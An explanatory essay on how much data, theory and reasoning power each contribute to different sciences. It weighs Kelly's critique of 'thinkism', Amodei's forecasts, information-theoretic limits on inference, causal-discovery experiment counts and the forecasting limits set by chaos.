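# How much data, theory and intelligence each matter in different sciences

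## What data, theory and thinking power each contribute to science

Scientists turn three inputs into knowledge. The first is data, meaning observations and experimental results, including those nobody has collected yet. The second is theory, a general account that explains known observations and predicts new ones. The third is cognitive capacity, the ability to reason, search and learn. The proportions vary widely between fields. A number theorist can work for years with a whiteboard and a laptop, while a particle physicist may wait a decade for a new machine before learning which of several good ideas is right.

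How much data, theory and thinking power each matter has become a practical question because AI directly adds only thinking power. A superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would start with the same telescopes, mice and journals as everyone else. Some fields would probably still move much faster and others might not, and people who have thought hard about it disagree about how many fields belong in each group.

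### Data, theory and cognitive capacity

Arguments about AI and science often fail to distinguish existing data from data not yet collected. A better reader can learn more from existing records, but nothing from measurements nobody has made. In a case from September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic prompted around 950 AI agents to search a massive DNA database, and the agents found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists now use to edit genes. The sequences were already in the database, but Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that the company's own experts don't know what the system does. Finding out will presumably require laboratory work.

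The amount of data is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that unclear data is a bigger problem in biology than scarce data. A huge set of protein measurements may not show which type of cell the proteins came from, or which part of the cell.

Theory is partly a store of past thinking. An engineer who designs a large bridge today calculates from known laws instead of building trial bridges. Those laws came from the thinking of Newton and many successors, and from a great many observations, so the engineer inherits both. Theory also helps with new thinking, because it narrows down which measurements are worth making and lets researchers spot results that conflict with it. This makes it hard to separate what data, theory and thinking each contribute. When a chemist settles a question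 in an afternoon, the thinking done that afternoon may have contributed least to the answer. A field can also have plenty of theory and still be stuck for lack of data. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have developed a wide range of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

Cognitive capacity can grow in quality, speed or number of copies, which is roughly the division the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, his speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective one consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality one does intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. More copies help with work that can be split into parts, such as searching a database. More speed shortens a long proof but doesn't make cells grow faster, so a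 mind running at 100 times human speed would experience a two-week cell culture as nearly four years. Higher quality might reduce the number of cultures needed. Amodei's essay assumes all three in an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs at 10 to 100 times human speed and exists in millions of copies.

### The marginal return to intelligence

How much a field depends on thinking is a separate question from how much it would gain from more thinking. Suppose a bakery's only oven can bake 200 loaves a day. One baker makes 150, and a second raises the total to 200, the oven's limit. A third adds nothing, even though the three average about 67 loaves each and there would be no bread without bakers. The oven has become a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are.

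The marginal return to intelligence applies the same idea to research: it is how much faster a field progresses when intelligence increases and everything else stays fixed. Amodei adapted the phrase from economists, who talk of marginal returns to labour, land and capital. A field's history isn't enough to establish this return. More brilliance might not bring more discoveries, even where brilliant people made many of the great ones, because such people may already be waiting for experiments to be done. Better thinkers might still speed up a field that has long relied on experiments, by needing fewer of them or finding better ways to do them.

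The numbers here are mostly guesses. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, supposes that deep thought and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, and finds a tenfold speed-up plausible. Removing nine tenths of the time a job needs would make it ten times faster. If thinking took only a tenth of the time, instant thought would make the job about 11% faster. But this 11% figure assumes that a better thinker would still run every experiment a worse one did, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence and science is about whether that's true.

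### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made an early case for the importance of experiments in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He argued against the Singularity, the idea that a machine smarter than humans would make itself smarter still and then solve the remaining technical problems almost at once. He quoted a scenario in which the machine solved protein folding in a few hours, emailed rush orders to peptide laboratories and, two days later, received proteins that assembled themselves into a nanotechnology device. Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

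Kelly calls this mistake "thinkism", which he later defined as the fallacy that only a lack of thinking power holds back future progress (Kelly, 2017). He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, and that nobody could get fusion working within a day by thinking over every past fission experiment. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

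The obstacle differs somewhat in each case. For the collider, the data doesn't exist, and collecting it would take an enormous apparatus. For the cell, much of the obstacle is time, because metabolic processes can take a while and a study of ageing has to wait for its subjects to age. Fusion is closer to engineering, where people have to build prototypes and see how they fail.

Kelly also argues that simulation doesn't remove the need to wait for real-world results. A model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, so somebody has to check it against the real thing, which takes as long as the process itself. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.

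Kelly's arguments are convincing against instant progress but much weaker as arguments about how fast science could advance. He expects a super AI to speed science up, and even to ask questions no human would ask, but he never estimates by how much. A tenfold acceleration would be consistent with nearly everything he wrote. His remark that thinking is "only part of science; maybe even a small part" is about its average importance, and we can infer little from that about the value of adding more.

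### Are the rates of experiment fixed?

An early reply, *Think Twice* (2013), disputes the assumption that experiments have an inherent pace. It separates the question of how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion from whether anyone can experiment faster than humans are used to.

According to the reply, an AI could run experiments faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and could choose better ones. Laboratories were already running experiments in parallel when the reply appeared. One screening machine transferred 1,536 compounds at a time, 23 nanolitres of each, and produced 1,536 dose-response curves per cycle without human handling. With better sensors, ten cells might yield as much information as a million used to. A mind that chose its experiments well might learn from ten what a less capable one would need a thousand to learn. The goal may also require less knowledge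 than Kelly supposed, since doctors might be able to repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up without fully understanding the cell.

The reply supports the claim that existing data could go further by citing inventions that came long after their components were available. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and for most of that time nobody used them to look at cells. These cases are suggestive but hard to weigh, because hindsight makes the missing step look easy. The reply also acknowledges that vaccination may have had to wait for cell theory, and that complex gears may have needed a bigger and more stable society than ancient Greece.

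*Think Twice: A Response to Kevin Kelly on Thinkism* overstates how much time a superintelligence could save. It speculates that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds, but none of its methods would make experiments on living animals nearly that fast. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that researchers need many months to breed a mouse colony to the correct genotype, and that some disease models give a first meaningful result only after the animals have aged. In the LessWrong discussion of *Think Twice*, one reader added that particle accelerators have no Moore's law, the steady doubling that made computer chips so cheap, and expected the slowest parts of civilisation to hold back the rest. Kelly's rates therefore seem easier to speed up than he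 thought for screening compounds, but about as hard as he thought for ageing.

### Amodei's five limits and his forecast

Amodei's essay came sixteen years after Kelly's post and shares a lot of its ground. He too rejects the instant Singularity. He finds it equally implausible that real-world data and social factors would leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add. His list of what limits intelligence, or has to accompany it, has five entries:

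- Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware have their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another, so a project like a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can shorten.
- Need for data. His example is particle physics again. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
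- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a starting measurement a thousand times more precise buys only about ten extra days.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws, clinical-trial requirements and people's unwillingness to change their habits. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, which both work.
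- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy.

Physical laws are absolute limits, and chaos seems nearly as hard to overcome. The other limits may loosen over time, because intelligence can be used to reduce them. For example, researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or improve the clinical-trial system. Amodei imagines that bottlenecks will limit intelligence everywhere at first, but that it will increasingly find ways around them.

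That is how he arrives at his forecast that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He guesses that roughly one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring or intervening in living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on random search. Many began as scrappy projects that others thought unpromising. Some could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, a large population of AIs could pursue many at once.

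He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Over 10 years that is the same average pace, but a decade leaves time for several rounds of experiments too slow to fit into one year. Clinical trials worry him less than one might expect. He thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

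Amodei's argument depends mostly on the tenfold figure, and the evidence for it is anecdotal. People who make repeated discoveries may have the best-equipped laboratories. Researchers also ran many experiments on what CRISPR did in bacteria during the 25 years before it became an editing tool, and a better thinker in 1990 couldn't have skipped them. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. He gave investors a version of the forecast in November 2026, in the video for Anthropic's share offering, though as EconoTimes noted in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), the essay's timeline starts only once powerful AI exists. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that pharmaceutical executives and medical experts respond that AI can't bypass drug development, trials and approval.

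One could also fault Amodei for caution, since outdoing a Nobel laureate is a lower bar than superintelligence. He expects smarter AIs to follow, but thinks they would matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would by then limit the pace of progress. That depends on how hard those factors are to change, and he and Kelly mainly disagree about this. Kelly mostly treats the pace of experiments as fixed by the world, while Amodei thinks it depends partly on thinking, since someone has to think of the instruments. Each could be right about different fields.

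Several kinds of evidence help show how much data, theory and thinking power each contribute to science. Mathematical results put bounds on what anyone could infer from limited data, which helps in judging claims like the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that a superintelligence would already be considering general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. Economic models show how much a scarce input can limit what plentiful ones contribute. The historical record shows what past discoveries had to wait for, and contests compare methods using the same data. AI systems also now have results in fields from mathematics to drug research.

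## How much a perfect reasoner could infer from a few observations

Probability theory limits how much anyone, even a superintelligence, can learn from a given set of observations. This limit is easy to calculate in simple cases. It's much harder to say how close human scientists already come to it, and much of the disagreement about what a superintelligence could work out is about this question.

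### Evidence in bits

Bayesian updating is the standard account of learning from evidence. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), and after each observation raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a one in five chance of having an infection, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test comes back positive, and positive results are eight times as common in infected patients as in others. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 4, a probability of two in three.

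The number of bits in a piece of evidence is the number of times it doubles the odds. The doctor's test multiplied the odds by eight, which is three doublings, so it provided three bits. Picking out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses takes about 30 bits, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. Thirty yes/no tests are enough if they never err and each one splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. Nobody could reliably find the right hypothesis with 20 tests, because 20 yes/no answers have only about a million possible combinations.

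Real tests do err. If a test gives the wrong answer with probability p, each answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits on average, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that the errors add. When 40% of answers are wrong, H is 0.971 and each test is worth only 0.029 bits. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, studied searches through a sorted list with unreliable comparisons. They put the minimum number of comparisons at roughly log₂(n) divided by 1 − H(p) for a list of n items, plus an extra amount that grows with the certainty required. For a billion hypotheses the first part works out as follows:

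| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per test | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 56 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 158 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 1,030 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | about 104,000 |

No reasoner can beat these figures, but it's easy to do worse. A researcher facing 40% errors might ask the same 30 questions as before and repeat each one until a majority vote was trustworthy. Keeping the overall risk of a mistake to 1% would take around 8,000 tests. Choosing questions more cleverly could cut that by a factor of about seven, but better reasoning couldn't reduce it any further. An instrument that erred 10% of the time instead of 40% would reduce the number of tests far more, and a superintelligence might well design one, though someone would still have to build it.

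The bound also assumes that errors are independent. Repeating a measurement a thousand times on a badly calibrated machine mostly repeats the same error. On the other hand, the example assumed that all billion hypotheses were equally likely. If existing theory had already ruled out all but a thousand of them, the researcher would need 10 bits instead of 30.

### Solomonoff induction and its bound

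Scientists don't start with a finished list of hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a way to consider every hypothesis a computer could express. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a stream of data, and a program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so every extra bit halves its weight. The reasoner discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the others' predictions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever and a program that prints ten zeros followed by ones both fit the string perfectly, but the first is shorter in an ordinary programming language, so the reasoner would expect another zero.

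Solomonoff proved that this method's total expected error is limited. Let μ be the true process behind the data, and let K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The error at each step is the squared difference between the method's probability for the next bit and the true probability. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states that the expected sum of these errors over an endless sequence is at most (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ), or about 0.35 times K(μ). For a process whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, so we should expect fewer than 1,400 predictions that bad. When the process involves no chance, the number of wrong predictions can't exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement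 Learning* (2016).

This result is the best theoretical support for the idea that a great mind could learn a great deal from little data. The error depends on the length of the program that generates the data, however complicated the data looks. But the result leaves out a lot.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, so real reasoners have to approximate it. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and there is no general way to tell which ones will.

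Program length also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is the shorter program, and a reasoner using it would expect a one next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the method by arguing that switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant, so the predictions converge as data accumulates. It adds that the choice matters only for short sequences, and much less if the reasoner starts with existing scientific knowledge. Neth objects that computable approximations don't always converge, so the guarantee holds only for a method nobody can run. Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the dependence either, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this gives the same class of priors.

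Finally, the theorem is about prediction, not about finding the true theory. The rule "falling things gain 9.8 metres per second every second" predicts an apple's fall about as well as general relativity does and is a much shorter program.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's claim about the apple comes from his short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to flicker, transmitting a picture at one bit per second over about a month and a half. Humanity, whose average IQ in this world is 140, spends ten years on each picture. By the third it has a decent theory of the physics of another universe, and the fourth adds little. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the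 third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks humans are very far below it.

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a long rebuttal. It takes aim at a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, namely that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Several of the objections still matter for the weaker version:

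- Later frames add less and less. Once a viewer knows that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 didn't.
- Apples don't visibly attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each drift about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Measuring that attraction took a purpose-built balance with a 160-kilogram ball, shielded from the wind.
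- Other explanations look simpler. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.
- The pictures might not show the real world. titotal's own apple and grass were computer graphics, and the code behind them included neither theory of gravity.

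The spaceship is an odd choice of rival, because it's close to where Einstein started. Czarnecka and Czarnecki (2020), in *Gravitational time dilation, free fall, and matter waves*, recount that in 1907 he began with the observation that physics is the same in a steadily accelerating frame as in a uniform gravitational field. A superintelligence that took the spaceship seriously might be on its way to general relativity.

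Still, the apple's motion contains very little information. If the camera measures its height to one part in a thousand, each frame gives about 10 bits, so three frames give about 30. About 20 of those bits go to working out where the apple started and how fast it was moving, which leaves about 10 for the acceleration. Checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame, because some constant acceleration will fit any three heights.

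Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably reply that the frames show much more than motion. Shading reveals that the apple is round, shadows indicate a light source, and the shine on the skin depends on how light reflects. A reasoner might work from there towards a theory of light, and from light towards relativity. An uncompressed webcam frame can hold nearly a million bytes, and the laws of physics may take far fewer to describe. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and perhaps only a tenth of that.

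But most of that million bytes describes this particular apple, including the speckles on its skin. A webcam also measures only three broad bands of colour, too coarse to show the spectral lines that reveal the structure of atoms. And a program that reproduces the frames from the laws of physics needs rules that connect the laws to the pixels, such as where the camera is and how it turns light into numbers. Part of this takes surprisingly few bits. Hutter estimates that picking out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, with 3 more for the Earth and 33 for one person among 7 billion. But his count leaves out how the camera works and the random quantum events that led to this apple. A program that draws a red disc and moves it down the screen faster and faster needs almost none of this information.

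The difference between Einstein's predictions and Newton's is also tiny. According to *GPS Coordinate Time and TAI*, clocks at the Earth's surface run slow by about 7 parts in 10 billion compared with clocks far away. Relativistic corrections there are roughly the same size, so over a one-metre fall they come to less than a nanometre. If the camera has a thousand pixels per metre, that is less than a millionth of a pixel. Czarnecka and Czarnecki show that slow clocks can account for falling itself. They treat the apple as a wave, which bends towards the ground because time runs slower lower down. But the speed they derive is v = gt, the same as Newton's.

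If two theories predict an observation equally well, it provides zero bits for choosing between them, so the choice depends on the prior. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind used to curved geometry, while titotal thinks it obviously takes more symbols. This is the reference-machine problem again, and three frames can't resolve the disagreement. If general relativity needed just 100 more bits than a rival that fits equally well, its weight would be lower by a factor of about 10^30.

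Yudkowsky's sentence is therefore probably true as he worded it, at least for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. General relativity would be among the reasoner's hypotheses, but in Solomonoff's scheme so would every other computable theory, even before the first frame, and the falling apple would barely raise general relativity's ranking. titotal seems right about what would count as knowledge, and also agrees that an AI given the results of every human experiment could have worked out physics far faster than humans did.

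### Is human intelligence already near the limit?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, argues that intelligence has little room for improvement. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats intelligence as efficiency in learning, a definition meant to allow comparisons between machines and people. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith discusses on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a tower higher, because further improvements eventually become hard to notice. He grants that individual people aren't quite at the bound and that machines will be faster and remember more, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

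Any well-defined problem certainly has a limit beyond which better reasoning can't help. In the noisy-test example, a researcher who needs 8,000 tests has plenty to gain from thinking better, while one who needs only 1,200 has very little. But we can't infer from the ball metaphor how close human intelligence is to that limit. Yudkowsky thinks even Einstein was immensely far from it, and nobody can check by comparing people with Solomonoff's ideal, because nobody can run it.

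How much a perfect reasoner could infer from a few observations probably varies from task to task. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that people are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting events such as elections, where much of the outcome depends on chance, but far from it in chess. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that performance can only be optimal for a particular set of problems, and that human minds evolved for problems with only a few parts. Someone can record 500 variables in a notebook but still has to think about them a few at a time. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where decades of work by people with notebooks and supercomputers had not.

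AlphaFold is evidence against Chollet's view in at least one field, because it learned from protein structures that biologists had already measured. Human experts had the same data but left much of it unused. Smith thinks there may be many more regularities like those AlphaFold learned, which a machine could use even though they are too diffuse for a person to grasp or write down. He calls them "cloud laws" and gives human language as the clearest example. Nobody knows how many sciences contain them.

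### Skills that need practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most skills there is normally no relevant data to learn from, so even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data, would achieve nothing. Reed is responding to the idea that AI systems, which many people expect to improve their own sample efficiency, could automate AI research inside a data centre and become superhuman at everything.

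He distinguishes writing about a task from a record of someone doing it. Programmers leave behind their code, which is one reason AI learned to program quickly. Negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company leaves no comparable archive, only advice and commentary. Training on that, he says, is like trying to teach a chess program from commentary without ever showing it a game.

An isolated system could try to get round this by practising in simulation, but Reed doubts it could tell whether its simulation was any good. Some of the data it would need doesn't exist yet, because customers and voters reveal what they want only when somebody offers them a choice. A harder objection for Reed is that a system could be deployed knowing little and then learn extremely fast on the job. He answers that nobody could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test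 it on.

That answer seems weak. People learn unfamiliar jobs using abilities that evolved for quite different ones, and mathematics, code and games already offer a fairly wide range of problems. "Zero" is also an exaggeration, since a good manual helps even someone who has never used the machine. Reed's argument works better as a claim about when practice has to begin than about how much of it a superintelligence would need, because a learner that needs 10 attempts where a human needs 1,000 still has to make those 10.

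Laboratory science also depends on unwritten skills, as does the manufacture of its instruments. Smith describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-making machines, which are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks that different employees use, sometimes without noticing. A perfect reasoner couldn't find those tricks in a library. Smith suggests that sensors in the factory could record them, which would make them available as data.

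### Short laws and long lists of facts

Solomonoff's bound suggests sorting the sciences by how long a description of their subject would have to be. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) distinguishes laws, which compress a huge number of observations into a short statement, from initial conditions, which don't compress and which someone has to look up. This division can change, since scientific progress often consists of finding that what looked like a brute fact follows from a law.

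Mathematics is at one extreme. Its standard axioms fit on a page or so and every theorem follows from them, so a perfect reasoner could prove whatever is provable without making any observations. Some questions, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can't be settled from those axioms, but laboratory data wouldn't settle them either. Fundamental physics also has short laws, but the standard model includes about 20 numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory supplies them. Knowing each to ten digits would take under 700 bits in total. That is very little information, but each bit can be extremely expensive to collect.

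Chemistry and materials science mostly follow from known physics. In principle, the difficulty of the calculations holds them back, so a great deal more thinking could replace many measurements, though not the ones that establish what is in a given flask.

In biology, by contrast, a human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which makes it nearly 40,000 times as long as Hutter's larger estimate for the laws of physics. Much of it results from accidents over billions of years, so no one could derive it from first principles. Medicine also depends on each patient's history, and ecology, geology and economics depend heavily on what happened to occur in particular places.

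The world that researchers can observe contains a great deal of information, although some physicists would object that it only looks complicated. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* argues that simple laws and simple initial conditions could together generate everything, including trees and rabbits. That may be true of reality as a whole, if it contains every branch that quantum mechanics allows. But *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* points out in response that natural laws operate within any single branch, which is also where researchers observe all this information.

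Intelligence can still play a large role in a science that depends on many facts if people have already collected them, as with DNA databases. Other facts are new in every case. A perfect theory of cancer might explain why tumours mutate and what each mutation does, but a doctor would still have to sequence a patient's tumour to find out which mutations it has.

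## When new experiments are unavoidable, and how good design reduces them

Sequencing a tumour shows which mutations it has, but not which of them make it grow. To find out, researchers usually have to change something, for instance by repairing one mutation in cultured cells and checking whether the cells stop dividing. Telling cause from effect is one of three obstacles that can force scientists to collect new data, however well they reason about the data they have. The other two are chaos, which makes even very precise measurements go out of date, and equations that scientists know but can't solve. Extra intelligence probably helps most with the equations.

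### Telling cause from effect

Suppose two genes in a type of cell, X and Y, are either both active or both inactive, and each case occurs half the time. X might switch Y on, or Y might switch X on. Both explanations predict the same observations, so looking at a million more cells wouldn't show which is right. But they predict different results if a researcher forces X off. Y will be off in every cell if X controls Y, but still active in half of them if Y controls X.

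The same problem arises when the correlation is imperfect. For any two variables, P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y), so a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X can both reproduce any observed frequencies exactly. So can a model in which something unmeasured causes both. To choose among them, a researcher needs either a prior assumption or an intervention, meaning an experiment that sets a variable's value instead of just recording it.

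The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, such as whether people who take a certain drug recover more often. The second is intervention, such as whether giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate. The highest is counterfactual, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, set out by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, data from one level almost always leaves questions at higher levels undetermined. "Almost always" here means that exceptions exist, but a causal system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

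In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) calculated how much information can be missing from observations. One example amounts to a panel with a master switch, ten relays that copy the switch, and ten lamps. A lamp lights only if the switch and every relay wired to it are on. In normal use everything goes on and off together, so nobody can learn the wiring by watching. There are 100 possible wires between relays and lamps. If each is equally likely to be present or absent, the chance of guessing them all correctly is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. Neither more observations nor more intelligence improves those odds. But ten experiments are enough to find all the wiring, each forcing one relay off to see which lamps stay dark.

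Intelligence can help by supplying better assumptions. Emadi shows that observations are essentially enough for someone who already knows which variables directly affect which, as long as the random influences on those variables are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs. If some variables share a hidden cause, observations may not be enough even with that knowledge.

People already have a lot of this kind of knowledge. They don't need an experiment to know that a falling barometer doesn't cause storms, because they know how barometers work. A superintelligence could presumably apply such knowledge to far more cases than human researchers do. But much of it came from interventions, and it's less useful for a newly discovered gene that resembles nothing anyone has studied. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes the need for prior causal knowledge as "no causes in,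 no causes out".

### How many experiments it takes

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments would reveal every causal link among N variables. In each experiment, the researcher sets some variables at random, so that nothing else can influence them, and observes the rest. With 1,024 variables, randomising one at a time takes N − 1 = 1,023 experiments in the worst case, even if the researcher uses earlier results to choose each experiment. If the researcher can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 = 11 experiments are enough.

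Each pair of variables needs an experiment that randomises one and leaves the other alone. One way to arrange this is to give each variable a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so ten experiments cover every pair. All ten randomise the variable numbered 1111111111, which hides anything that would normally influence it, so the researcher adds an eleventh round of observation only.

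Many laboratories can't randomise hundreds of things at once, so Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for a limit of k variables per experiment: (N/k − 1) + (N/2k)·log₂(k). For 1,024 variables it gives the middle three rows here:

| Most variables the researcher can randomise at once | Experiments that are always enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 8 | 319 |
| 32 | 111 |
| 128 | 35 |
| 512 | 11 |

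These figures allow for the worst case, in which every variable is linked to every other. In sparser systems, passive observation reveals some of the directions of cause and effect. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer are unrelated, but on mornings when the grass is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler ran. This pattern suggests that wet grass is the effect and the other two are causes.

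Eberhardt and colleagues make demanding assumptions. They assume that the variables have no unmeasured common causes and no feedback loops, that nothing biases which cases end up in the sample, and that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are statistically independent of which. Real cells have many feedback loops, and biologists measure only part of what goes on in them. Each "experiment" here is a whole study made up of many measurements, and picking out a single gene's direct effect while 512 others vary at random could take an enormous number of samples. Biologists can suppress several genes at once, but Eberhardt and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as randomising them.

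A superintelligence wouldn't gain much from the binary-number design, since people already know it. It might gain more by inventing ways to control many variables at once. Controlling 32 variables at a time instead of one cuts the number of experiments by a factor of about nine, and doing so depends on laboratory technique.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across chaos, the exponential growth of small errors, when he restarted a weather simulation using numbers from a printout. According to the American Physical Society, the computer had stored .506127, but the printout showed only .506, and Lorenz assumed the difference wouldn't matter. The simulated weather soon took a completely different course.

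If an initial error δ grows by a factor of e^(λt) after time t, it reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ, at about

T ≈ (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ).

T is the forecast horizon, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. Because of the logarithm, each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds about 6.9/λ to the horizon.

The planets are a slow example of chaos. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) found that errors in their positions grow tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, about the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the position to 15 millimetres would add only 30 million years to the forecast. Exact knowledge of a real starting state is never possible (*Chaos at fifty*, Physics Today), so better measurement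 cannot remove the limit entirely.

Better reasoning can still answer different questions about the same system. Nobody can predict where Mercury will be in a billion years, but without any new data, Laskar investigated whether it could ever hit Venus. He ran several simulations whose starting positions differed by 15 metres, kept the one in which Mercury's orbit became most stretched, and repeated the process from there. After 13 rounds, covering less than 3.5 billion years, he had a path that allowed a collision. The same method produced no collisions when he tried to stretch the orbits of Venus, the Earth or Mars.

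### Does weather have a fixed limit?

Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather is harder to predict than ordinary chaotic systems. Under the formula above, a forecaster could in principle predict as far ahead as they liked by measuring precisely enough. In Lorenz's account, errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

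Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives the example of a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes adds three and a half days, because errors at the newly visible scale double twice as fast. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) days, which never exceeds 14. Lorenz estimated the limit of prediction at about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

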